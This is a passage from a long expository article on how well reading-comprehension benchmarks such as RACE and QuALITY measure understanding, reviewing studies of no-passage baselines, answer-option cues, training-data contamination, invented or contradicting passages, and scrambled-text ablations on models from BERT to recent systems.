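Adding the passage and question to the options raised RoBERTa's accuracy by only six points on the EASY items, compared with 17.5 points on the HARD items. The graduate students scored ten points lower on the EASY items than on the HARD ones, which suggests that people do not notice or do not trust the cues in the options. But the students answered only 100 items in total, so this difference could easily be chance.

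The HARD scores make the models look somewhat worse than they were. Yu and colleagues selected these items partly because similar models had answered them incorrectly when given only the options. A model with the same biases will score below the 25% expected from random guessing if it ignores the passage, and RoBERTa scored 22.5% without it. Some of the smaller models scored between 24% and 31% on the HARD set with full input. Yu and colleagues describe such results as close to random guessing, but the models may have gained more from the passage than that comparison implies.

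Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built precautions into the question-writing process for *QuALITY*. The passages are stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of the 22 writers read a passage in full before writing questions about it. Five other people then saw each question and its options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and had five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people answered after reading the whole text without a time limit. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong but the unhurried ones agreed on an answer, the question went into the HARD half of the benchmark and its writer earned a bonus.

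The time limit was meant to catch questions that a quick search could answer, but it should also catch guessable ones, since guessing the answer doesn't require reading the passage. Pang and colleagues also minimized overlap between the writers of the training and test questions, so that a model would gain little by learning one writer's habits.

These measures did not bring no-passage accuracy down to chance. The best question-only model, DeBERTa trained on RACE and then QuALITY, scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the HARD half. With extracts from the text, it scored 55.4%. It therefore achieved about 60% of its above-chance accuracy without the text, a larger share than RoBERTa's 38% on RACE. But DeBERTa saw only about 300 words of each article, and Pang and colleagues suspected that it made poor use of them. A model that read better could score the same without the passage but higher with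 it, which would make the share much smaller.

### Prompted models from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4's results on QuALITY support this. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) asked models QuALITY's questions without the articles to check whether the articles were obscure enough for an experiment on teaching models new facts. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the article and 86.1% with it, while GPT-3.5 scored 44.8% and 72.6%. GPT-4 did better than DeBERTa without the article, but only 43% of its above-chance accuracy was available without the text, because it also did much better than DeBERTa with the article.

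Yang and colleagues added the article's title and author to each question, which may have helped the models recall articles from their training data. In their main experiment, they used GPT-4 to generate a large amount of new text about the articles and trained Llama 3 8B on it. This raised the model's no-passage accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. The questions had not changed, so a high no-passage score may reflect the text a model was trained on as well as how the questions are written.

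*Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) reports much lower scores on QuALITY without the document. Microsoft's small model Phi-3 scored 26.6% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8%, both close to the 25% expected by chance. Yang and colleagues gave their models five solved examples and let them reason before answering, which may explain much of the difference between two such similar Llama models. If so, a prompted model's score near 25% may show only that the prompt did not get the model to guess well.

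Some newer benchmarks are harder to answer without the passage. On *LongBench v2* (2024), whose questions concern long documents, most models scored between 25% and 30% without the document. For *OKBench* (2025), which generates questions from recent news, human annotators who guessed before reading each article got 10% right. That would be worse than chance on a four-option test, which can happen when the wrong options look more plausible than the right one. Using recent news also helps because a model whose training ended earlier can't have learned about it.

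On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, average accuracy on one task fell from 73% to 31% when the researchers withheld the document. The model could still answer questions about well-known facts, such as the 2030 date for the world's malaria targets. It failed on details specific to a document, such as how many obstacles the text listed.

Results on other formats need different baselines. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested four open OLMo models without passages. They correctly answered only 2% to 6% of the questions in SQuAD, where the solver has to supply the answer. They scored between 36% and 61% on BoolQ, where random guessing would score about 50% because the questions are yes-or-no. On SQuAD 2.0 they scored 52% to 56%, mainly because about half of its questions have no answer in the passage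 and the prompt allowed "unanswerable" as a reply. A model that always gave this reply would score about 50%.

Nobody appears to have published a no-passage score on RACE or OneStopQA for a prompted model from 2025 or 2026. The latest no-passage scores on RACE come from fine-tuned models that are several years old. The models that now score above 90% on RACE have far more background knowledge and may have seen its questions in training. The test would be easy to run, since it needs only the existing questions with the passages deleted.

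## Is it prior knowledge, memory or reading?

A solver that picks the correct answer without the passage may have done so in any of four ways, all of them possible for the Penny Black item about who thought of stamps. It can use cues in the options, such as how unlikely "Tom" sounds as an inventor. It can use general knowledge, if it has read about Rowland Hill elsewhere. It can infer from the question and options that the story is about a reform, which a named gentleman probably proposed. Or it can recall the item itself, which has been on the internet since at least 2017. No-passage accuracy counts correct answers from all four, so RoBERTa's 47% on RACE doesn't show which it used.

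A correct answer that comes from cues in the options, general knowledge, recall or inference is not evidence that the solver understood the passage, but the four point to different faults. Cues are the item writer's fault, and rewriting the options can remove them. General knowledge is a problem only with solvers that have it. Most fourteen-year-olds in China probably don't know who invented the postage stamp, while most language models do, so the item may test reading in the pupils but not in the models. Recall has nothing to do with how an item is written, and one that has leaked into a model's training data may still work well for a solver that has never seen it. Inference is the hardest case because working out what a missing text must have said is a lot like reading, as the SAT researchers found.

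### Guessing the question from its options

Recent models can infer some answers from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 chose the correct option for 55.7% of the ARC items, where chance is about 25%.

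Each model was tested on each benchmark with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 comparisons when the models were given only the choices, and in at least 25 when they were also given the question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer barely raised its choices-only accuracy. Most of the choices-only success therefore doesn't seem to depend on long written deductions.

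To see what the models were doing, Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of reasoning from three models on ARC items, some leading to the key and some not. They found five strategies:

- recalling a fact that makes one option true;
- ruling out options that are false, such as one in which spiders eat grass;
- noticing a pattern, for example that three of the options are non-renewable resources;
- guessing the missing question and then answering it;
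- using a superficial cue, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

Balepur and colleagues regard only the last as a shortcut that bypasses what the test measures. When a model guessed the question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, its guess matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. They conclude that success from the choices alone is not always a flaw in the benchmark or the model, since the model may be using knowledge and inference that the test was meant to measure.

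The gap between 83% and 9% has more than one possible explanation. A model might pick an option because of some cue and then make up a question to fit. If that option happened to be the key, the made-up question would be more likely to resemble the real one. The model's written reasoning can't rule this out, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In one of three checks on this, Balepur and colleagues altered 42 items by duplicating the key or making it false, and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. They still call the reasoning only "soft evidence".

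Patterns are also difficult to distinguish from superficial cues. One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. They count choosing the odd one out as a shortcut, but it is hard to see how it differs from picking the one renewable resource out of four.

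Memory is another possible explanation. Balepur and colleagues could not exclude it, though none of the guessed questions matched an original word for word. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) treat this kind of guessing as a sign of memory. They showed 12 models the options of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8%. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. But more capable models also reconstructed more questions, as one would expect if they were inferring them from distinctive options. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that their method can't separate inference from recall. Newly written questions could separate the two, because a model can't have memorized a question that didn't exist when it was trained.

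### Free answers instead of options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue from choices-only success that multiple choice tests whether a model can separate a correct answer from incorrect ones, when people want to know whether it can produce one.

After being fine-tuned to pick the key from the options alone, Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options per item, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. If it solved some items and guessed the rest at random, it solved about 19% of MMLU and 34% of MMLU-Pro. The extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, may have made the keys easier to spot. The model also scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of an older benchmark chosen partly to reduce this problem. Without fine-tuning, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options. Much of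 what it learned must therefore have been statistical differences between keys and distractors, which is closer to using superficial cues than to guessing the question.

Their alternative is answer matching. A model gets the question without options and writes an answer, and a second model, which has the correct answer, decides whether the two match. To test this, Chandak and colleagues used hard problems from a mathematics benchmark, where a program can check written answers reliably. They compared each way of grading with the program's verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement:

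| Way of grading | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging answers without the correct one | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model had picked the correct option but could not produce the answer. On two harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, answer matching agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Answer matching also changed the ranking of several models.

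The medical questions show a similar difference. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. If the models had guessed at random on the questions they couldn't answer without options, accuracy would have risen only to about 63%, so the options also helped in other ways. Some of that help may be legitimate, because an exam question can be too vague to have one right answer until the options narrow it down. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions before their human grading.

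These results show that multiple choice is a poor substitute for written answers when testing the ability to produce answers. But a reading test is meant to measure comprehension, and a pupil who can't explain Alice's behaviour may still recognise the reason for it in a list. Many teachers would say that the pupil understood the story.

### Why the defence is weaker for reading items

Both studies mainly concern tests of knowledge. If a model works out that an ARC item is about exothermic reactions and remembers which object produces one, it has shown that it knows some school science, which is what ARC tests. A model that works out that a RACE story is about the invention of the stamp and remembers Rowland Hill has shown that it knows some postal history, but this is much weaker evidence that it can read the story, which is what RACE is supposed to test.

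The defence has some merit for reading items, since a solver that infers well without a passage may also understand passages well. But a correct answer reached by such inference is not evidence that the solver understood the passage, as with the SAT students who worked out a missing passage's theme.

Asking for free answers doesn't solve the problem either. It removes the cues in the options, but a model trained on text about Hill can write his name as easily as pick it. Some reading questions also depend on their options. For example, many titles would suit the Penny Black story, so a grader given only one correct title would have trouble judging the others.

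Solvers may even know the work that a test asks about. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) presents a benchmark of questions about well-known films. Given only a film's title and year with each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 answered between 38.8% and 40.7% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers dropped 151 of the 779 questions to bring the average down to 25%. As with the HARD half of ReClor, this removes the questions that particular models got right, and another model may know the answers to different ones. Some of the correct answers may also have come from cues in the questions instead of memories of the films. Testing the models without the titles as well would have helped to distinguish the two.

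### Invented passages

A tester can make prior knowledge useless by inventing the people, places and events in a passage. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model write more than 6,000 linked documents about them in two versions. One version has real names. The other has the same sentences with invented names, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent. Related names change together, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, its university becomes the University of Metrovale.

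The 1,200 questions require facts from two or more documents. One asks who gave his name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. The answer is George Vancouver, which a model may know without any documents. In the other version, the actor is Derek Veylan and the city is Metronis.

Gu and colleagues gave six models the questions without documents and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. The models averaged about 20 on the real version and almost zero on the invented one. When given ten documents that included all the necessary ones, the models did at least as well on the invented version as on the real one. This is good evidence that prior knowledge was not raising their scores when they had the text. Gu and colleagues suggest that familiar names may even have distracted them. Real names still helped when a model had to search for the documents,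 but this has more to do with finding texts than with reading them.

Real names in a benchmark can have a large effect on scores. In an early trial of *MemGym* (2026), an agent benchmark that tests whether a model retains information over a long task, models with no memory of the documents still scored between 0.70 and 0.85. The average was 0.113 after the developers replaced real names and numbers with fictional ones, though they fixed other faults at the same time.

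Even when names are invented, a solver can still sometimes answer without understanding the passage. The solver still knows that universities have students and that people avoid paying when they can. In the Penny Black story, calling Hill "Sir Edmund Vale" would stop a postal historian from answering from memory, but a solver could still guess that a knight is a likelier inventor than Tom. Lexical matching also works as well on invented passages as on real ones. A test therefore needs difficult questions as well as unfamiliar names.

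### Passages that contradict known facts

A tester can also change a passage so that reading and knowledge lead to different answers. If the story credited Tom with the idea of stamps, a model that chose Tom would be following the passage, and one that chose Hill would probably be relying on memory.

In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) argue that passages contradicting what a model knows are a bad way to measure comprehension, because a model may understand a false statement and still decline to repeat it. They wrote three versions of 50 simple items. In the true version of one item, the passage says that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, and the question asks what she fought for. The contradicting version says that she fought for immigrants' rights. In the invented version, "the Zogloxians" fought for women's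 rights. The models they tested did almost perfectly on the true and invented versions. On the contradicting version, GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, as did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. The sentences were equally easy to understand, so the lower scores must reflect the conflict with what the models knew.

The 50 passages were single sentences that stated the answer, so near-perfect scores on the invented version show little about understanding. Basmov and colleagues made the items harder by changing the grammar. A reader can't tell what Zorg is from "Zorg could have been a stew", so the correct response is to say that. The 2024 models made many more mistakes on such sentences.

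A larger experiment shows how much the results depend on the instructions. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, collected 3,629 questions about news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write a true and a false passage for each. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with three sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. The second told it to check the passage and then treat it as the main basis for its answer. The third told it to use only the passage. The table shows how often each model gave the false passage's answer.

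| Model | Earlier events, basic instructions | Earlier events, check the passage | Later events, passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 92.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 88.5% |

("Earlier" events happened before the models' training data ended, and "later" ones happened afterwards.)

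With the same false passages, o4-mini gave the false answer to 34% of questions under basic instructions and 87% under another set. It could evidently find the answer in most of the passages, so the lower rate reflects which source it relied on. Instructions also affected results with true passages. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passages, its accuracy on earlier events fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

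A reading test that uses contradicting passages should therefore tell the model to answer according to the passage. The way a false claim is presented also affects the model's answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement, such as one giving a country the wrong capital, with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it. All 31 models gave the false answer a higher probability after the fluent passage than after the bare statement, with a median increase of 0.19.

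Material that contradicts real-world facts can still reveal genuine failures to use a text. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered the values in tables of real facts and kept the questions the same. Models could often report a single altered value correctly, but overall they were less accurate on the altered tables. In many of the answers that changed, the model's explanation had started to use real-world facts instead of those in the table, so a model that can report an altered value may still fail to use it throughout a chain of reasoning.

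### Passages written after training

Tests on recent news, like OKBench, need neither invented passages nor passages that contradict known facts. The later events in Lai and Huang's study took place between November 2024 and April 2026. The six models correctly answered 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about these events without a passage, and 71.6% to 86.9% with a true passage and the basic instructions. The passage raised the models' scores by 69.8 to 82.3 percentage points.

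Two features of the test make that gain look larger than it would on RACE. The models had to write their answers, so they had almost no chance of guessing correctly, and Lai and Huang told them to say when they didn't know. The questions were also simple and factual, and a program had checked that each true passage contained the correct answer, so a good word-matching method might have answered many of them. The experiment shows that the models got their answers from the passages, but not that they understood much of what they read.

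A question based on a recent text can still have an old answer. One question, taken from an entry for April 2026, asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Any model trained after 2018 could know that he was lieutenant governor. Tests built on recent events also become outdated as newer models learn about those events. Lai and Huang recommend keeping the old questions to compare models on the same material, adding new ones regularly, and reporting results on the two sets separately because they may differ in difficulty.

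### How much of RACE models have seen

RACE has none of these protections. Researchers usually check for contamination by searching a model's training data for word sequences that also occur in the benchmark. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, flagged any RACE item that shared 13 consecutive words with a training document. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model, used a similar method.

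| Model | Part of RACE | Items flagged | Accuracy on flagged items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | High school | 1,580 of 3,498 (45%) | 47.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-3 | Middle school | 366 of 1,436 (25%) | 53.0% | 60.4% |
| GLaM | High school | 2,552 of 3,451 (74%) | – | – |
| GLaM | Middle school | 838 of 1,436 (58%) | – | – |

GPT-3 gained no obvious advantage from the overlap. On the high-school items the difference was 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so a benefit of three points could have gone unnoticed. GPT-3 did 7.4 points worse on the flagged middle-school items. Seeing an item in training should not make it harder, so these items were probably harder to begin with. Differences in difficulty can hide or imitate the effect of contamination, which is a general weakness of the method.

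A shared sequence of 13 words may also come from the passage alone. GPT-3's developers flagged 94% of DROP items, but found that the matching documents contained the passages and never the questions and answers. They argued that this gave the model no real unfair advantage, because it receives the passage during the test anyway. That argument is reasonable for scores with the passage but not for no-passage accuracy, since a model that remembers the passage can answer from memory, much as Llama 3 8B did on QuALITY after training on text about the articles.

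Results for other reading benchmarks are similar. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching huge text collections for exact matches, found that between 2.7% and 40.1% of a sample of SQuAD was contaminated, depending on the collection, so a model's exposure depends heavily on which text its developers used. But exposure doesn't always raise scores. SQuAD and BoolQ were both heavily contaminated in *DataComp-LM* (2024), yet the model did slightly better on the items that had not been flagged as contaminated. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) likewise found overlap with SQuAD but no gain from it. Its table of contamination results lists RACE but leaves the row blank.

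No newer contamination figures for RACE seem to have been published, and the old ones are weak evidence about today's models. GPT-3 got fewer than half of the high-school items right, so it can't have memorised many answers, but models that score above 90% might have. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, and a search for exact matches would miss a paraphrased or translated copy.

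Developers who can search their own data could learn more by testing flagged and unflagged items both with and without the passages. A model that has memorized the answers should do better on the flagged items in both conditions. If it has memorized only the passages, it should do better on the flagged items mainly when the passages are missing.

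## Do correct answers survive a scrambled passage?

A model may need the passage to answer an item but use very little of it. It might rely on a few key words and ignore the grammar that connects them, in which case it would score almost as well with the words in random order. Researchers can test for this by altering the passage in a specific way, such as shuffling its words, instead of removing it.

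### Removing what a skill needs

Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, turned this idea into a general method. They choose a skill that reading seems to require, such as using word order, and decide which feature of a text a reader needs in order to use it. They remove that feature and give the damaged items to a model that has learned to answer intact ones. If the model answers an item correctly both before and after the damage, they count the item as solvable without the skill. In symbols, if x is the item, y its key, f the model and σ the operation that removes the feature, an item is solvable without the skill when

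f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y

If a model answers a damaged item correctly, the item can be answered without the removed feature, but a failure shows only that this model did not find a way. Like a test without the passage, the method therefore gives only a minimum for how many items can be answered without the feature. It also cannot assess items that the model got wrong with the intact passage, so it works best with a strong model.

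A correct answer can survive scrambling by luck. A model guessing blindly among four options would keep a quarter of its earlier correct answers. Sugawara and colleagues averaged scores over five random shuffles, which makes the overall score more stable but does not identify the lucky items. Counting only the items that the model still answers correctly in all five shuffles would exclude most of them.

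The study defines 12 skills, drawing on Kintsch's account of how readers build up the ideas in a text and then integrate them. For example, the researchers shuffle the sentences to target the skill of following how sentences relate to one another, and delete the pronouns to target the skill of working out what pronouns refer to.

### BERT on damaged RACE passages

Sugawara and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model Google released in 2018, on RACE's intact training items. They then tested it on the development set, the items reserved for tuning, after damaging the passages. In the table, content words carry the subject matter, and function words are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but".

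| Passage given to BERT | Accuracy on RACE | Passage's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 68.8% | 100% |
| Sentences in random order | 66.8% | 93% |
| Content words only | 62.0% | 76% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 59.7% | 67% |
| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 52.1% | 40% |
| All words shuffled | 51.7% | 38% |
| Function words only | 43.2% | 8% |
| None | 41.0% | 0% |

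The last column compares each score with BERT's score without a passage:

benefit kept = (damaged − none) / (intact − none)

Sugawara and colleagues instead report each score as a share of the score with the intact passage. BERT kept 75% of its score when all the words were shuffled, but this figure understates the effect of shuffling because BERT could score 41.0% with no passage. The intact passage added 27.8 points to that and the scrambled one added 10.7, so scrambling removed about three-fifths of the passage's benefit to BERT.

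BERT still kept two-thirds of the benefit under a milder scramble, which shuffled the words within each sentence. The shuffled sentences did not reliably show who did what to whom, so many of the items BERT solved must be solvable from roughly which words occur near one another.

Smaller changes had almost no effect. BERT lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points when the researchers deleted pronouns, causal words such as "because", or logical words such as "not" and "if", or replaced numbers with random ones. This is weaker evidence that RACE neglects these kinds of reasoning, because few items may depend on a single such word and a reader can often do the reasoning without it. If "because" is deleted from "Alice refused the letter because she already knew Tom's news", the reader can still work out why she refused, but has to reason about causes to do so.

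### Replacing words with codes

In the harshest test, Sugawara and colleagues replaced each word with a code showing only its part of speech and a number. A word kept the same code throughout an item, so a solver could see that it recurred but not what it meant. BERT, trained and tested on the coded text, scored 26.1% on RACE, close to chance.

BERT did far better at extracting answers from the passages of SQuAD v1.1, where its word-overlap score fell only from 91.5% to 61.2%. One SQuAD question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858. In the coded passage, the codes for "Virgin", "Mary" and "appeared" come shortly before those for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". BERT marked the right three nouns, presumably because the question contains the same codes for Mary's appearance. It could find the answer by matching the repeated codes, without knowing what any word meant.

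This strategy seldom works on RACE because teachers usually reword the passage in the options. If the passage uses "admiration" and the correct option uses "praises", the two words have unrelated codes. Sugawara and colleagues therefore think that multiple-choice items may be better than answer-extraction items at requiring understanding beyond pattern matching.

The advantage is real but limited. A solver that knows "praise" and "admiration" are related can connect them without using any grammar, so the result rules out matching identical words but not matching paraphrases. The result is also a failure by BERT, and by the method's logic a failure does not prove that the items require the missing feature. BERT may have learned badly from the codes. When the researchers retrained it on two other damaged versions of RACE, the training did not converge in the time they allowed.

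### What people could still answer

Sugawara and colleagues wanted to see whether BERT was solving damaged items in a way that people could follow. They took 20 RACE items that BERT had answered correctly with intact passages and had human annotators judge whether each damaged passage still contained a reasonable basis for the answer.

| Damage | Solvable by people | Answered correctly by BERT |
|---|---|---|
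| Content words only | 95% | 90% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 75% | 85% |
| All words shuffled | 30% | 75% |
| Words replaced by codes | 10% | 25% |

When all the words were shuffled, the annotators judged six items solvable and BERT answered 15 correctly. BERT therefore got at least nine items right that the annotators had not judged solvable. One of these is about Chris Ulmer, a teacher in Florida who starts his class by calling up each student for admiration and a high-five. The correct answer is that he praises his students one by one. In the shuffled passage, "admiration", "congratulation" and "individually" are scattered among dozens of other words. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that BERT relied on biases in the options and in their relation to the passage that people cannot easily detect.

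The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who had to find a rationale while BERT only had to pick an option. BERT could answer many RACE items with no passage, so some of its 15 successes probably didn't depend on the scrambled text. A person forced to choose might also have guessed the Ulmer item from "admiration" and "individually". Asking people to pick an option for every scrambled item, and using more than 20 items, would have given a better comparison.

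The annotators also checked whether a reader could restore the original text. If a solver restores the word order and then uses it to answer, the item does require word order, even though it can be answered correctly from the shuffled text. The annotators judged that readers could almost never restore the shuffled text. Readers could guess the missing function words in 15% of the RACE items, but did not need those words to answer. The annotators found no item in the sample where restoration explained a correct answer, but they assessed what people could restore, and a model may be able to restore more.

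### Training BERT on scrambled passages

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead damaged the training items and tested BERT-large on intact ones. They reasoned that nobody could learn to read from the damaged items, so whatever BERT gained from them must be something other than the ability to read.

| BERT's training items | Middle-school RACE | High-school RACE |
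|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.6% | 64.7% |
| Passage shuffled | 63.2% | 56.6% |
| Passage and question shuffled | 60.6% | 55.0% |
| Question removed | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Passage removed | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Passage and question removed | 41.9% | 45.3% |

All these scores are well above chance and above the 29% a solver would get by always choosing the longest option. Si and colleagues conclude that BERT does not need correct syntax to solve the task and mainly learns how keywords lead to the answer.

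The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. BERT had already learned a great deal about English grammar from ordinary text before it was trained on RACE. Training on scrambled passages may have taught it only to choose the option that best fits the passage, and it could then have applied its earlier knowledge to the readable test passages. A comparison between the two studies hints that it did so to some extent. Si and colleagues' BERT, trained on shuffled passages and tested on readable ones, averaged 58.5% over the whole of RACE. Sugawara and colleagues also trained BERT on passages with all the words shuffled, but tested it on shuffled passages, and it scored 54.7%. Readable test passages may therefore have raised the score of a model fine-tuned only on scrambled ones by about four points. The comparison is rough because the studies trained BERT separately and used different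 sets of items.

### A nonsense sentence at the end of the passage

Si and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence of how BERT answered. They trained it normally and left each test passage intact, but added a string of nonsense at the end, made by shuffling the words of the question and all the distractors together. They reshuffled if the result was too close to the original order or still contained a distractor word for word. In an example from another benchmark, the question is what time some people wake up in the morning, the correct answer is "seven o'clock" and the distractor is "9:00 am". The added string is "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?"

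The string contains no claim, so it gives a reader no reason to change an answer. BERT's accuracy still fell from 75.6% to 41.0% on middle-school RACE and from 64.7% to 34.5% on high-school RACE. It lost about two-thirds of its above-chance accuracy on the middle-school questions and about three-quarters on the high-school questions.

Averaged over all of RACE, BERT scored about 36% when one nonsense sentence was added to a readable passage, but 51.7% in Sugawara and colleagues' test, where the whole passage was scrambled into nonsense. This makes sense if BERT compares the words in each option with those in the passage, but would be very odd if it worked by following the text. Shuffling a passage leaves its vocabulary unchanged, so the correct option matches as many words as before, whereas the added sentence contains every word of every distractor.

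BERT also often chose nonsense over a readable answer when the distractors were shuffled sentences. In one RACE item, the question is why Jenny stays at home, and according to the passage, she has no job and so stays at home to cook. Si and colleagues replaced each distractor with a shuffled sentence from the passage, so that one read "is tired often . day a 's work after He very". The key was then the only readable option, so a test-wise student would pick it without looking at the passage. Across the two parts of RACE, BERT picked the key only 48.3% and 43.3% of the time.

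Si and colleagues assume, without reporting a test, that people would still answer correctly. The assumption seems safe for the options, but a few readers might take a garbled line about 9:00 as a correction to the passage. BERT's RACE training also contained no nonsense, so the attack may partly measure the effect of unfamiliar input. Training BERT on some passages with nonsense added, then testing it on new ones, would show how easily it could learn to ignore such sentences.

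### Different routes to the same answer

The ablation experiments are better evidence about items than about models. If BERT picks the correct answer from a scrambled passage, and not by luck, the item can be solved without word order. But BERT, like the SAT students, may approach the item differently when the passage is readable.

A benchmark maker can accept this limitation, because if many items can be answered without the intended skill, a high score is poor evidence of that skill, however a particular model answered them. Finding out what a model did with intact passages requires a test like Si and colleagues' nonsense sentence, which leaves the original text readable and makes the suspected shortcut lead to a wrong answer.

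Newer models can find another way to reach an answer when the text they are given is damaged. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) damaged written chains of reasoning, rather than reading passages, and asked models for the final answer that each chain led to. When the chain was deleted altogether, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of a set of competition mathematics problems if it could write freely, because it worked them out again, but it solved none if it had to answer at once. A model that can write at length before answering may similarly piece together a plausible story from a damaged passage and answer from that.

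Forcing an immediate answer did not make the models depend fully on word order. On multiple-choice science questions, three models kept between 42% and 71% of the benefit of a chain of reasoning after the researchers shuffled all its words. This looks similar to BERT's 38% on RACE, but a chain of reasoning often states its answer outright, while RACE usually requires the reader to connect the passage with a reworded option.

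### Can models restore scrambled text?

By 2023, researchers could no longer assume, as they reasonably could in 2019, that a model was no better than a person at restoring a passage with scrambled letters. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters inside every word but kept the words in order, so that "Jon Rahm won" became "oJn amRh wno". GPT-4 removed about 95% of the errors, counted as the single-letter edits needed to recover the original. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, scrambled text raised its accuracy over random letters by 87.8% as much as the original text did. It also did much better than other models on DREAM, a benchmark of dialogues from English exams for Chinese learners, though it had more trouble with questions that needed arithmetic. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that models rebuild such words mainly from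 their letters, whereas people rely more on context as the scrambling gets worse.

Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, tested whether models answer scrambled questions correctly because they first restore the word order. They gave two older models, LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5, science questions with two short facts that together imply the answer. Shuffling the words of the facts barely lowered accuracy. But when asked to put the shuffled sentences in order, LLaMA 2 succeeded on only 10% and Flan-T5 on 21%, mostly short ones. The models could therefore rarely have restored the exact sentences before answering. Deleting the words that the facts shared with the answer lowered accuracy much more than shuffling did, by 14 to 34 points.

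Exact restoration is a strict standard, however, because a solver can recover a sentence's meaning without its original wording, and many scrambled sentences have more than one sensible order. Kang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* by scrambling four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean that each have only one conventional order. None of the 12 models restored more than about 31% of the expressions when answering directly. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, restoring 62%, up from 20%. Models often explained an expression correctly while getting its order wrong, so a model that fails to restore a text exactly may still have recovered its meaning.

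RACE's development passages average about 327 tokens in 20 sentences. Shuffling words within each sentence leaves groups of about 16 tokens to reorder, and a strong model might manage many of these. Shuffling the whole passage mixes all 327 tokens, which makes the original order far harder to restore. If a current model did well when words were shuffled within sentences but badly when the whole passage was shuffled, a plausible explanation would be that it was restoring the order within sentences.

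Some scrambled sentences are impossible to restore with certainty. "Alice handed the envelope back to the mailman" and "The mailman handed the envelope back to Alice" contain the same words, so a model that sees them scrambled can only choose the more likely event. Items that ask about such reversible events, with the less likely version in the passage, would distinguish models that use word order from models that guess it. RACE probably has few such items, since teachers had no reason to write them.

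### Passages in nonsense words

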